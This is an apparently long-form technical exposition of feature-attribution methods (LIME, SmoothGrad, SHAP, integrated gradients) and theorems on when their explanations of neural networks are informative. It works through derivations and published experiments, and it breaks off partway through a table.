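Taylor's bound requires second derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have everywhere. The network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, with kinks along the borders between them. Inside a region the Hessian is zero, so if all the samples fell in the same region as the input, the formulas for linear models would hold exactly. But that region may be far smaller than the area the samples cover, and the input can lie on a border. In the two-pixel match model, the input with both pixels equal to 1 lies on a kink, so the model isn't linear in any neighbourhood of that input, however small.

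*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) describes how kinks affect gradients. A ReLU unit contributes fully to the gradient when its incoming sum is just above zero and not at all when it is just below, so a small change in the input can remove or restore a whole component of the explanation. Noise softens this switch. If noise makes the incoming sum normally distributed with mean $z$ and standard deviation $s$, the unit is on with probability $\Phi(z/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 0.31 when $z$ is half a standard deviation below zero and 0.69 when it is half a standard deviation above.

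Satkiewicz and colleagues use such soft switches only in the backward calculation, so the network's predictions don't change. They soften only layers with hard switches, such as ReLU, because treating each unit's switch separately assumes that the units vary independently, which they consider less plausible in networks with attention. In attention and similar layers, they instead treat the input-dependent factors as constants when differentiating. Of the three networks they tested, the two convolutional ones therefore used only the softening, and the transformer used only the constant factors. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the ordinary gradient with the modified one gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation across the three networks.

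### The shared limit of SmoothGrad and a continuous LIME

SmoothGrad averages the network's slopes at noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear function to the network's outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the two procedures can have the same limit. They analysed C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features, which adds Gaussian noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does, and fits a linear function to the outputs by ordinary least squares. Unlike LIME, it has no patches, ranges, weights or penalty.

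Their theorem is short enough to prove here for one feature. Let $a=x+\varepsilon$ be a noisy copy, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The least-squares slope converges to the covariance of $a$ and $f(a)$ divided by the variance of $a$, which is $\mathbb E[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$. SmoothGrad converges to $\mathbb E[f'(x+\varepsilon)]$. The derivative of the Gaussian density at $\varepsilon$ is $-\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ times the density, so integration by parts gives

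$$\mathbb E\bigl[f'(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

Statisticians know this identity as Stein's lemma. With several features, the same holds for each of them.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts works only if integrating the derivative gives back the function. ReLU networks meet this condition because they have kinks but no jumps, while decision trees don't. For a tree that jumps from 0 to 1 at the input, SmoothGrad returns 0 because the slope is zero on both sides, while C-LIME converges to about $0.4/\sigma$. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME's public code for images, which uses masks as samples.

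The two methods approach their shared limit at different speeds. Let $G$ be the greatest length of the gradient. For a total error of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad needs at most

$$n= C\,\frac{G^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac d\delta$$

noisy copies, for some constant $C$ that they don't specify. For C-LIME, on a model with outputs between −1 and 1, they prove

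$$n= C\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\bigl(\varepsilon\sigma^2,\ \varepsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x\rVert,\ \lVert x\rVert,\ 1/\sigma^2\bigr)^2}$$

SmoothGrad's bound grows with the steepness of the network. C-LIME's bound does not depend on steepness, but it becomes very large when the noise is small. Part of C-LIME's bound is an artefact of the proof, since the bound becomes infinite for an input at the origin even though moving the origin does not change the slopes of a linear fit with an intercept.

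Agarwal and colleagues tested the theorem on three small networks, each with two layers of ten smooth (ELU) units. One classified simulated points with two features, one predicted bankruptcies of Polish companies from 15 features, and one predicted from 11 features whether a visitor to an online shop would buy something. The two methods' explanations nearly matched after about 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the theory requires. A less-trained network, with 86% accuracy instead of 96%, needed more copies.

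SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME in these experiments, and a simple calculation suggests why. If the function is a sum of identical parabolas, one for each of $d$ features, the squared error of each C-LIME score is about $(d+4)/2$ times that of SmoothGrad for the same number of copies. With 15 features, the ratio is 9.5. The curvature from the other features adds noise to C-LIME's linear fit but doesn't affect the derivative with respect to the feature being scored. On a rougher function, C-LIME has the smaller error.

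### A smooth explanation of a blurred network

Averaging over noise amounts to explaining a different function, a blurred copy of the network:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

C-LIME's limit is the gradient of $f_\sigma$ at the input, and so is SmoothGrad's when the network has no jumps. This gradient cannot be steep. By the covariance formula, the slope of $f_\sigma$ in the direction of a unit vector $u$ is $\mathbb E[(u^\top\varepsilon)f(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$. If the output never exceeds $M$ in size, then

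$$\bigl|u^\top\nabla f_\sigma(x)\bigr|\le\frac{M\,\mathbb E|u^\top\varepsilon|}{\sigma^2}=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac M\sigma\approx\frac{0.8M}{\sigma}$$

The bound depends on the network only through $M$, so it holds for a tree or an attention layer of any steepness. A function that jumps from $-M$ to $M$ at the input attains it. The same method bounds the second derivatives of the blurred copy $f_\sigma$ by about $0.97M/\sigma^2$, so $f_\sigma$ always meets the Hessian condition, which the network itself may fail.

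Agarwal and colleagues use a similar argument to show that nearby inputs get similar explanations. They state that if the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, the limit explanation changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of change in the input. The constant $1/2$ is too small, because the function $|x|$ has $G=1$ and its SmoothGrad limit changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at zero. The result holds with $0.8$ in place of $1/2$.

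The blurred network is guaranteed to be close to linear only over distances well below $\sigma$, because the remainder in its Taylor expansion can reach $0.48M$ at a distance of $\sigma$. In high dimensions, the samples are much further from the input, typically about $518\sigma$ for InceptionV3, which has 268,203 input values. The scores are the exact slopes of the blurred network at the input, but they may not describe how either the blurred or the real network changes between the input and the samples.

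Blurring can also remove behaviour that matters, as this function of one feature illustrates:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$$

The function $x+0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $x$, but its derivative, $1+100\cos(10{,}000x)$, swings between −99 and 101, so a raw gradient is nearly useless for describing the trend. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-50}$, and SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converge to a value that equals 1 to about 20 decimal places.

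Reaching that limit takes far fewer noisy copies with outputs than with gradients. The derivative has a standard deviation of about 71 across the copies, so SmoothGrad needs $71^2/0.1^2$, or about 500,000 copies, for a standard error of 0.1. C-LIME fits a line to outputs that scatter around it by 0.007. Its slope has a standard error of about $0.007/(0.001\sqrt n)$, which falls to 0.1 at about 5,000 copies. If the input noise is ten times larger, C-LIME needs only about 50 copies, while SmoothGrad still needs 500,000.

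The noise level determines which function the explanation describes. Noise of 0.00001 barely smooths the ripple, so the limit again ranges from nearly −99 to nearly 101. Neither answer is wrong, because they describe steps of different sizes. A slope of 1 describes large steps well, but a step of 0.0003 from a trough of the ripple to the next crest raises the output by 0.02, about 65 times as much as that slope predicts. We can dismiss the ripple here because we know the rest of the function is a straight line, but nobody knows that about a trained network.

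### LIME against integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui tested directly whether the formula for linear models predicts LIME's explanations of deep networks. Since one gradient is unreliable, they averaged the gradient along the straight line from the photograph $\xi$ to its painted-over version $\bar\xi$:

$$g_u=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl((1-\alpha)\xi+\alpha\bar\xi\bigr)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha,\qquad \beta_j^{\text{approx}}=\sum_{u\in J_j}(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)\,g_u$$

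The second expression is LIME's formula for a linear model in which pixel $u$ has weight $g_u$. The terms inside the sum are the scores of another explanation method, integrated gradients. The approximation is exact for a linear model.

They computed the integral in 20 steps and ran LIME with its default settings, except that they adjusted the patches for the smaller pictures. For each network, they explained the most likely label for each of 1,000 test images. They then compared the top five patches from LIME with the top five from integrated gradients using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. They did the same for the top ten.

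| Network | Images | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy | Overlap, top 5 | Overlap, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 330,000 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, 1 block | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1 million | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like, 2 blocks | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 600,000 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like, 3 blocks | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 550,000 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 3.5 million | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
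| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 8.0 million | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 23.9 million | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share about 2.6 of their five patches. Five patches picked at random from the 60 would share about 0.4, for an overlap of 0.05. So the linear formula still partly predicts LIME's output on a network with 159 layers, but it misses almost half of the patches that LIME would highlight. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the unmatched patches are often close to each other in the picture, and that the scores differ considerably even where the lists agree.

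The overlap falls as depth grows, but other factors change too. The drop from 0.71 to 0.43 coincides with a change of dataset, and the overlap expected by chance may differ between the two datasets. If a small picture had only ten patches, two random picks of five would overlap by 0.35 on average, the same figure as InceptionV3 on large photographs. Among the ImageNet networks, depth, size and accuracy rise together. The three VGG-like networks make the cleanest comparison, since their accuracy is nearly constant and the deeper ones have fewer parameters. Their overlap falls from 0.81 to 0.71. LIME's sampling error also lowers the overlap, and comparing repeated runs of LIME would show by how much.

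A high overlap is also weaker evidence for local linearity than it appears. The averaged gradient describes the whole path from the photograph to the painted-over picture, so agreement with LIME suggests that one linear function roughly fits the network across that distance, but doesn't imply that the network is linear near the photograph. On a random forest, the approximation fails completely because every gradient is zero and LIME's scores generally aren't.

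The architectures in this test date from 2018 or earlier, and none is a transformer. Transformers usually have smooth units instead of ReLU, so they have second derivatives, but these may be large because attention can be very steep. LIME behaves differently on convolutional networks and transformers in at least one respect. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) varied the colour that LIME paints over patches. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the top patches under different colours agreed hardly more than random picks would. Removing LIME's top patches flipped that network's predictions about as often as removing random ones, but flipped a vision transformer's predictions more often than removing random ones. The experiment didn't compare LIME with integrated gradients, so the overlap on a transformer could be higher or lower than InceptionV3's 0.35.

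## What an explanation reveals about the rest of the model

Scores can converge, and even match a network's slopes near the input, without the user learning how the network treats other inputs. The sum and dip models from the two-pixel example had identical scores, and only a user who knew the function class could predict the output for a half-dimmed pixel. Günther and colleagues built a general theory around this dependence on prior knowledge. Their paper, first circulated as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, starts from the conjecture that a model with useful explanations at every input must already be simple.

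The conditions that guarantee convergence don't rule out the negative results. The theorems about gradients assume a bounded input space, and the main negative theorem also assumes outputs between −1 and 1. All the theorems assume that the program computes the explanation exactly, without sampling error.

### How to measure what an explanation rules out

Suppose a user knows that a model $f$ belongs to some function class $\mathcal F$, and has seen its prediction at the input $x_0$. The functions that could still be the model are

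$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

The user then receives an explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$, which leaves

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

It isn't enough for the second set to be smaller. The gradient of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, so learning that it is zero at $x_0$ rules out only the trees that split exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore require the remaining set to be less complex, and they measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, toss a fair coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each, and pick the function in the set that best matches the tosses. The average quality of the match is the set's Rademacher complexity:

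$$R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can fit any coin tosses has complexity 1. A single function has complexity 0, because it can't adapt to the tosses. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$. Under this definition, an invented explanation that doesn't depend on the model is uninformative. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is also uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

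How much an explanation reveals about the rest of the model depends on $\mathcal F$. Take a model with one feature, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, and let $f(0)=0$, $x_0=0$ and $n=1$. If the user knows that $f$ is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, the candidates are the lines $wx$. The best match at $x$ is $|x|$, which averages 0.5, so the complexity is 0.5 before the explanation. The gradient identifies the line, so the complexity drops to 0. If the user knows only that $f$ is differentiable with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation.

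### Gradients

The second result holds for any number of features and any $n$. To prove it, let $g$ be any differentiable function that agrees with the prediction. The $n$ random inputs almost surely miss $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. Replacing $g$ by $f$ near the centre of the ball, and joining the two smoothly before the edge, gives a function with the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$ and the same outputs as $g$ on all $n$ inputs. So the functions that match the explanation can fit coin tosses just as well as those that match only the prediction.

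Some plausible restrictions don't rule out the patch. Limiting the steepness of the functions is not enough, because changing the slope over a short stretch barely changes the output. Knowing that the model stays within $\varepsilon$ of a straight line is not enough either, because the gradient may then describe only a ripple, like the one in the discussion of smoothing. Gradients are also uninformative for polynomials of unlimited degree, but they are informative if the degree and coefficients are bounded.

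What helps is a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that its length never exceeds $\alpha$ and that it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If the gradient at $x_0$ isn't zero, the function has to keep rising for some distance in the uphill directions. When the random inputs land there and the tosses call for low outputs, no function with the right gradient can match them, but the mirror image $2f(x_0)-f(x)$ can. This happens with positive probability, which is enough for the strict inequality. (A zero gradient needs a similar argument.)

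The inequality can be very slight. Return to the one-feature example, with slopes of at most 1 and an explanation that gives a slope of zero at the input. At a distance $t$ the output can reach at most $\beta t^2/2$ while $t\le1/\beta$, and $t-1/(2\beta)$ after that. For $\beta\ge1$ the complexity after the explanation is therefore

$$\frac12-\frac1{2\beta}+\frac1{6\beta^2}$$

| Limit $\beta$ on the change in slope | Shortest distance over which the slope can go from 0 to 1 | Complexity before | Complexity after |
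|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.452 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| No limit | arbitrarily short | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is informative in every row except the last, but with $\beta=100$ it removes only 1% of the complexity. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has no scale, and they leave open which values of $\beta$ would still allow practically useful explanations.

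### Shapley values

SHAP looks harder to defeat because its scores average the model's output over much of the input space. Interventional SHAP, the version in common use, gives scores at $x_0$ that depend on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. With two features, those points form a cross through $x_0$. If both features are continuous, a random input falls on the cross with probability zero.

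For decision trees of unlimited depth, this leaves room for another patch. Keep a tree's outputs on the cross, draw a tiny box around each random input that avoids the cross, and set the output in each box to match the coin toss. Then adjust the output slightly in one further box to restore the average. All the scores stay the same, and the tree now fits the tosses perfectly, so SHAP is uninformative. (The theorem needs an exception that Günther and colleagues don't state. If a model's average output is exactly 1, the highest value allowed, the scores and the prediction together reveal that average, and the model must equal 1 almost everywhere.)

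A small model on the unit square shows what this permits. Let the inputs be spread evenly over the square, and explain the prediction at the centre, (0.5, 0.5). The model outputs 0 wherever either coordinate is within 0.01 of 0.5. Everywhere else it outputs +1 on the left and −1 on the right. If $v(S)$ is the average output with the features in $S$ fixed at 0.5, then fixing either feature puts every point inside one of the strips, so

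$$v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=0$$

The average over the whole square, $v(\varnothing)$, is also 0, because the two sides cancel. Both SHAP values are therefore 0, as they would be for a model that always outputs 0. Yet on about 96% of the square ($0.98^2$), the first feature alone determines whether the output is +1 or −1.

Other methods aren't designed to do better at the centre, though one might by luck. The gradient there is zero. Tabular LIME with five ranges per column gives both features zero, because the centre lies in a middle range and the effects around it cancel out. With four ranges, the centre falls on the border between two of them, and LIME gives the first feature about 1.25 or −1.25, depending on which range the program assigns it to. A second SHAP explanation would also help. At the point (0.25, 0.75) the scores are 0.99 and 0.01, which describe the model fairly. But nothing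 in the first explanation would alert the user to ask for another. For the unrestricted classes, Günther and colleagues point out that collecting more uninformative explanations doesn't help, since the same patch works around each of the inputs.

SHAP becomes informative when the trees have a known maximum depth and $n$ is large enough. The proof picks random inputs and labels that use up all the leaves a tree is allowed, which forces its output on most of the remaining space and so pushes its average away from the true one. The only fact about the explanation that this proof uses is that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. The same is true of the proof for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid. A developer who disclosed just the average output, with no feature scores at all, would satisfy the same theorems. The model on the unit square is itself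 a tree of depth four, so among trees of that depth its SHAP explanation counts as informative, though it can't distinguish the model from a constant. (The theorem requires some probability everywhere in the plane, but a Gaussian centred on the same point meets that condition and gives the same two zeros.)

Every SHAP value has an exact meaning on an additive model, yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative when the one-feature functions in the sum can be trees of any depth. A deep tree can take one value in a narrow interval around $x_0$ and unrelated values elsewhere, so the SHAP values at $x_0$ need not reveal how the model behaves at other inputs.

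Correlated features cause trouble even on a known grid. Suppose two columns always hold the same number, such as one temperature recorded twice. All the data then lie on the diagonal of the square, but interventional SHAP also queries the model on mismatched pairs that never occur. For a prediction of 0.5 from a model with an average output of zero, the first score is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5+a-b)$$

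where $a$ is the average output with only the first column fixed and $b$ the average with only the second fixed. On a fine grid, both can be almost anything between −1 and 1. The first score can therefore lie anywhere from about −0.75 to 1.25 without any change in the model's output on real data.

Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient and don't prove a separate theorem about it, but for images their patch applies to LIME directly. The limit explanation depends only on the outputs for the $2^d$ masked copies of the photograph. A differentiable function can match the network in a small ball around each copy and behave in any way elsewhere. So if the user knows only that the network is differentiable, LIME's scores give no information about the network's output on any picture other than the masked copies.

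### Predicting the effect of changing one feature

Users usually want to answer a specific question about a model rather than reconstruct all of it. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether raising a particular number would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions of this kind. In its setup, a user sees one feature's score and has to decide how the output behaves when that feature changes by up to $\delta$ and the others stay fixed.

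Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over a baseline distribution. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient because they generally aren't complete.

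The theorem concerns any rule for choosing between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling", on the basis of the scores. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest probability of being right over all the models of the first kind, and its sensitivity the same for the second kind. Then

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with one half for each. The class of models has to contain functions that are arbitrary near the input and piecewise linear further away, which large enough ReLU networks can represent. The baseline must also put some probability outside the neighbourhood of the input.

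The proof needs only one active feature. Let the baseline be uniform from −1 to 1, let the input be 0, and let $c(x)$ be $x$ cut off at −0.1 and 0.1. Consider the two models

$$f_{\pm}(x)=\pm c(x)-2.47\,\max(|x|-0.1,\,0)$$

Both $f_+$ and $f_-$ output 0 at the input and −1 on average, so every complete method gives both a score of 1, even though $f_+$ is rising at the input and $f_-$ is falling. Each function has two kinks, and a ReLU network with three hidden units can compute it. The score is the output at the input minus the average output, and this difference doesn't determine whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

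*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, argues that this theorem is unsurprising because a linear summary should be expected to fail on a highly non-linear model. It presents its own impossibility result, for functions with a single group of correlated features, as more troubling. This understates what Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Their theorem requires a rich class of models, but the models that mislead the user can be as simple as the two above.

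A fairer objection is that specificity and sensitivity are worst cases. A rule could be right for nearly every model people train and still have no guarantee better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues respond first with an average over a simple family, $f(x)=ax^k-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. They explain the prediction at $x=1$ and conclude that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, with $k=2$ and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. The signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. (The proposition as stated also allows baselines that aren't centred on zero, and for those it can fail. With a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs differ only 2% of the time.)

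Their second response is an experiment on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. On almost every dataset, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at choosing the helpful direction and at identifying the features to which the output was most sensitive. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images.

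The tabular results are more informative because the simpler methods succeeded there, which shows that the scores could have contained the answer. Several problems confound the image results. The features were single pixels, whereas the SHAP program for images hides groups of pixels. LIME added Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of masking patches, and it fit at least 784 coefficients (the number of pixels in an MNIST handwritten digit) from 100 noisy copies. Sampling error and the penalty term may therefore explain much of its poor performance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data are closer to linear.

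They also show that a plain gradient, unlike SHAP, can be used to tell whether the output responds to a very small change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the model. Their proposition uses one size for the whole class of models, which works only if the models' curvature has a common limit. For example, the function $Kx^2$ has slope zero at 0 for every $K$, but its change over any fixed distance from 0 grows with $K$. A common limit on curvature also made gradients informative for Günther and colleagues.

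When a user has a specific question, querying the model is often easier than interpreting scores. Suppose the output can't change by more than 1 per unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. If it does, the output must differ from its starting value over a range of feature values at least 0.01 long, so five evenly spaced queries will either find some effect of the feature or rule the change out. For ten features that may act jointly, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works for a watermark of a few pixels but not for a whole photograph.

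### What the negative results leave open

An explanation that is uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition can still give users useful knowledge about the rest of the model, so their claim that users can't deduce "any tangible information" from one is too strong. Günther and colleagues also analyse anchors, which explain a classification by a rule such as "income above 50,000 and age between 30 and 40". A rule's precision is the share of the inputs satisfying it that get the same label as $x_0$. For trees of unlimited depth, they prove that an anchor is uninformative whenever its precision is below 1. But if a rule covers half of all inputs with a precision of 99%, a user can predict the label of a random input from that half and be right 99% of the time. Such an anchor doesn't lower the Rademacher complexity because the best-fitting tree is chosen after the $n$ inputs are drawn,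 and a deep enough tree can place its rare exceptions exactly on those inputs.

This objection fails for gradients. The patched function can have any outputs outside an arbitrarily small ball, so a gradient doesn't even support predictions that are right most of the time. SHAP supports such predictions only through the average output, which the user can calculate by subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction. For example, if outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the average is 0.98, at most 2% of inputs can have an output of zero or less. For a given average, how the sum of the scores divides among the features depends only on the outputs on the cross, where random inputs never land.

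Another objection is that training doesn't produce arbitrary members of a class. There is no known reason why a trained network would surround one particular input with narrow strips where its output is zero, as the model on the unit square does, and the theorems don't show that it would. An explanation that is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions can be informative for a smaller class within it, and networks trained on real photographs are a much smaller class. Nobody has described that class mathematically, though, so the theorems don't show whether explanations of trained networks are informative.

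The results also leave the question open for standard architectures. A ReLU network's gradient jumps at every kink, so no finite $\beta$ limits how fast it changes, and the positive theorem for smooth gradients doesn't apply. In an appendix, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for piecewise linear functions if the user knows the function's linear regions, but a user who sees only a ReLU network's scores doesn't know those regions. If the network can be of any size, a piecewise linear version of the patch makes gradients uninformative again. If its size is fixed, the number of regions is limited, much as a shallow tree has a limited number of leaves, but the paper has no theorem for that case.

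The theory carries over better to networks with smooth units. If all the networks in a class have the same such architecture and their weights stay below some limit, their gradients share common limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a bounded input space. Flipping the signs of the last layer's weights and adjusting its bias also produces the mirror image that the proof uses, provided the limit on the bias allows the adjustment. The proof then holds for any nonzero gradient, so the gradient of such a deep network is an informative explanation in the strict sense. The reduction in complexity may still be tiny, because a curvature limit shared by every network in the class is likely to be very large. In the one-feature example, $\beta=1{,}000$ would lower the complexity only from 0.5 to 0.4995.

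The paper sets out its framework for tabular data, but the theorems concern points in a space of any dimension, and Günther and colleagues say they also apply to images. They leave the implications for particular kinds of data to later work.

They also answer the objection that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, not to describe the rest of the model. They argue that LIME, SHAP and gradients all probe the model away from the input, so the explanation and the model's behaviour elsewhere constrain each other. They add that they want to judge algorithms, which may be impossible if each explanation stands alone. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses explanations to decide whether to trust a classifier, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their newsgroup posts. It has less force for a user who only wants to know what happens when LIME masks one part of a particular photograph,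 since the user can mask that part and see.

On the worst cases, Günther and colleagues argue that a developer who relies on a model's simplicity has to assert it. Without that assertion, or a promise that the explanation is stable nearby, they find it hard to see how current methods could be suitable for auditing or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. Their reasoning is sound, because knowing the function class gives the user information that the scores can't. But that knowledge could also come from measuring how simple trained networks are, so users wouldn't have to rely on the developer's assertion. Günther and colleagues also cite other theoretical work in line with their conjecture. They say that Hill and colleagues (2024) quantify how the uncertainty of local explanations grows as the boundary between a model's classes becomes more intricate,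 and that Bressan and colleagues (2024) characterise when simpler models can approximate complex ones.

### Explanations that hold over a stated region

Günther and colleagues propose attaching a range of validity to the explanation. A locally stable gradient explanation consists of the gradient at $x_0$, a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$, with the guarantee that any two gradients inside the ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$ differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between their points. They prove that this explanation is informative for all differentiable functions of limited steepness, whereas the gradient alone is not. At a distance $t\le r$ from $x_0$, the linear prediction is off by at most $\delta t^2/2$. With $r=0.1$ and $\delta=2$, the error inside the ball is at most 0.01.

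Some of the new information comes from the guarantee rather than the gradient. Without knowing the gradient, a user would still know that the model has no sharp ripples within the ball. For samples of two or more inputs, this alone lowers the complexity.

A guarantee of this kind is more informative when it covers a larger region, and for anchors this relation can be stated exactly. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 certifies the label of every input that satisfies its rule, apart from a set of probability zero. Trees of unlimited depth then cannot match half the coin tosses inside the region, and the best they can do on those is output a value close to zero. If the rule covers a fraction $c$ of all inputs, the complexity falls from 1 to $1-c/2$, which is 0.95 when the rule covers a tenth of the inputs and 0.75 when it covers half. A strong counterfactual, which is the nearest input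 with a different label, also certifies a region, because every input closer to $x_0$ than the counterfactual must have the same label as $x_0$. Counterfactual search programs usually return some nearby input with a different label without showing that it is the nearest, and Günther and colleagues prove that this weaker kind is uninformative for the large classes.

When a model has many input features, a small region around one input covers almost none of the input space. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills about one four-billionth of the space. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024, but the ball still fills less than a millionth of the space. From a guarantee over such a ball, a loan applicant can learn how a modest change in income would affect the model's output, but not whether the model treats some other group of applicants unfairly.

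Someone also has to establish the guarantee, and queries alone can't prove that an anchor has a precision of exactly 1. If 1,000 random inputs that satisfy the rule all get the same label, the user can be 95% confident that the precision is above 99.7%, which is useful but doesn't meet the theorem's condition. A developer with access to the weights can do more. For a ReLU network, the developer can compute the exact region around $x_0$ on which the network is linear, and certify the gradient there. Outsiders have to rely on what the developer reports. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor, or a group of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, and Günther and colleagues cite the work as showing that such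 checks are hard to do after the fact.

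## Evidence from trained deep networks

The negative theorems describe the worst function in a class, but a trained network may be much simpler. For methods that mask features, researchers can measure how simple it is, because these methods query only a small part of the network's behaviour.

### The function on masks

Once a program has fixed an input, its $d$ features and their replacement values, each mask gives one masked input and one output. LIME and SHAP therefore work with a function on $2^d$ masks, whatever the network behind it. That function is hard to summarise if it contains many interactions, or interactions among many features, and neither depends directly on the number of layers. Even a network with one hidden layer of 60 ReLU units can output 1 when an even number of 60 patches survive and 0 otherwise. This is a single interaction among all 60 patches, and LIME's limit score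 for each of them is zero. (Nor does the weaker match between LIME and integrated gradients on larger networks prove that those networks have more interactions, since integrated gradients also depend on half-faded images that LIME never queries.)

The earlier expansion into detectors applies to any function on masks, but its terms overlap, which makes it awkward for measurement. It is easier to code each feature as $s_j=+1$ when present and $s_j=-1$ when masked, and to write

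$$f(s)=\sum_{S}c_S\prod_{j\in S}s_j$$

Each coefficient $c_S$ belongs to one set of features, and the size of the set is the order of the interaction. When fair coins choose the masks, the products are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant $c_\varnothing$. With equal weights, LIME's limit surrogate keeps the constant and the single-feature terms and drops the rest. Its $R^2$ is therefore

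$$R^2=\frac{\sum_j c_{\{j\}}^2}{\sum_{S\neq\varnothing}c_S^2}$$

and the LIME score of feature $j$ is $2c_{\{j\}}$. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list conversions for many other scores. In the notation used here, their formula for the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j=2\sum_{S\ni j,\ |S|\text{ odd}}\frac{c_S}{|S|}$$

For an example with three features, take a sentence that Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use in *SPEX*: "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns this praise into criticism. Suppose a toy model looks only at "never", "fails" and "impress". It outputs 1 if "impress" is present and the two negative words are either both present or both masked, and 0 otherwise. Its expansion has four equal terms:

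$$f=\tfrac14\bigl(1+s_{\text{impress}}+s_{\text{never}}s_{\text{fails}}+s_{\text{never}}s_{\text{fails}}s_{\text{impress}}\bigr)$$

| Word | Drop in output when only this word is masked | LIME score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
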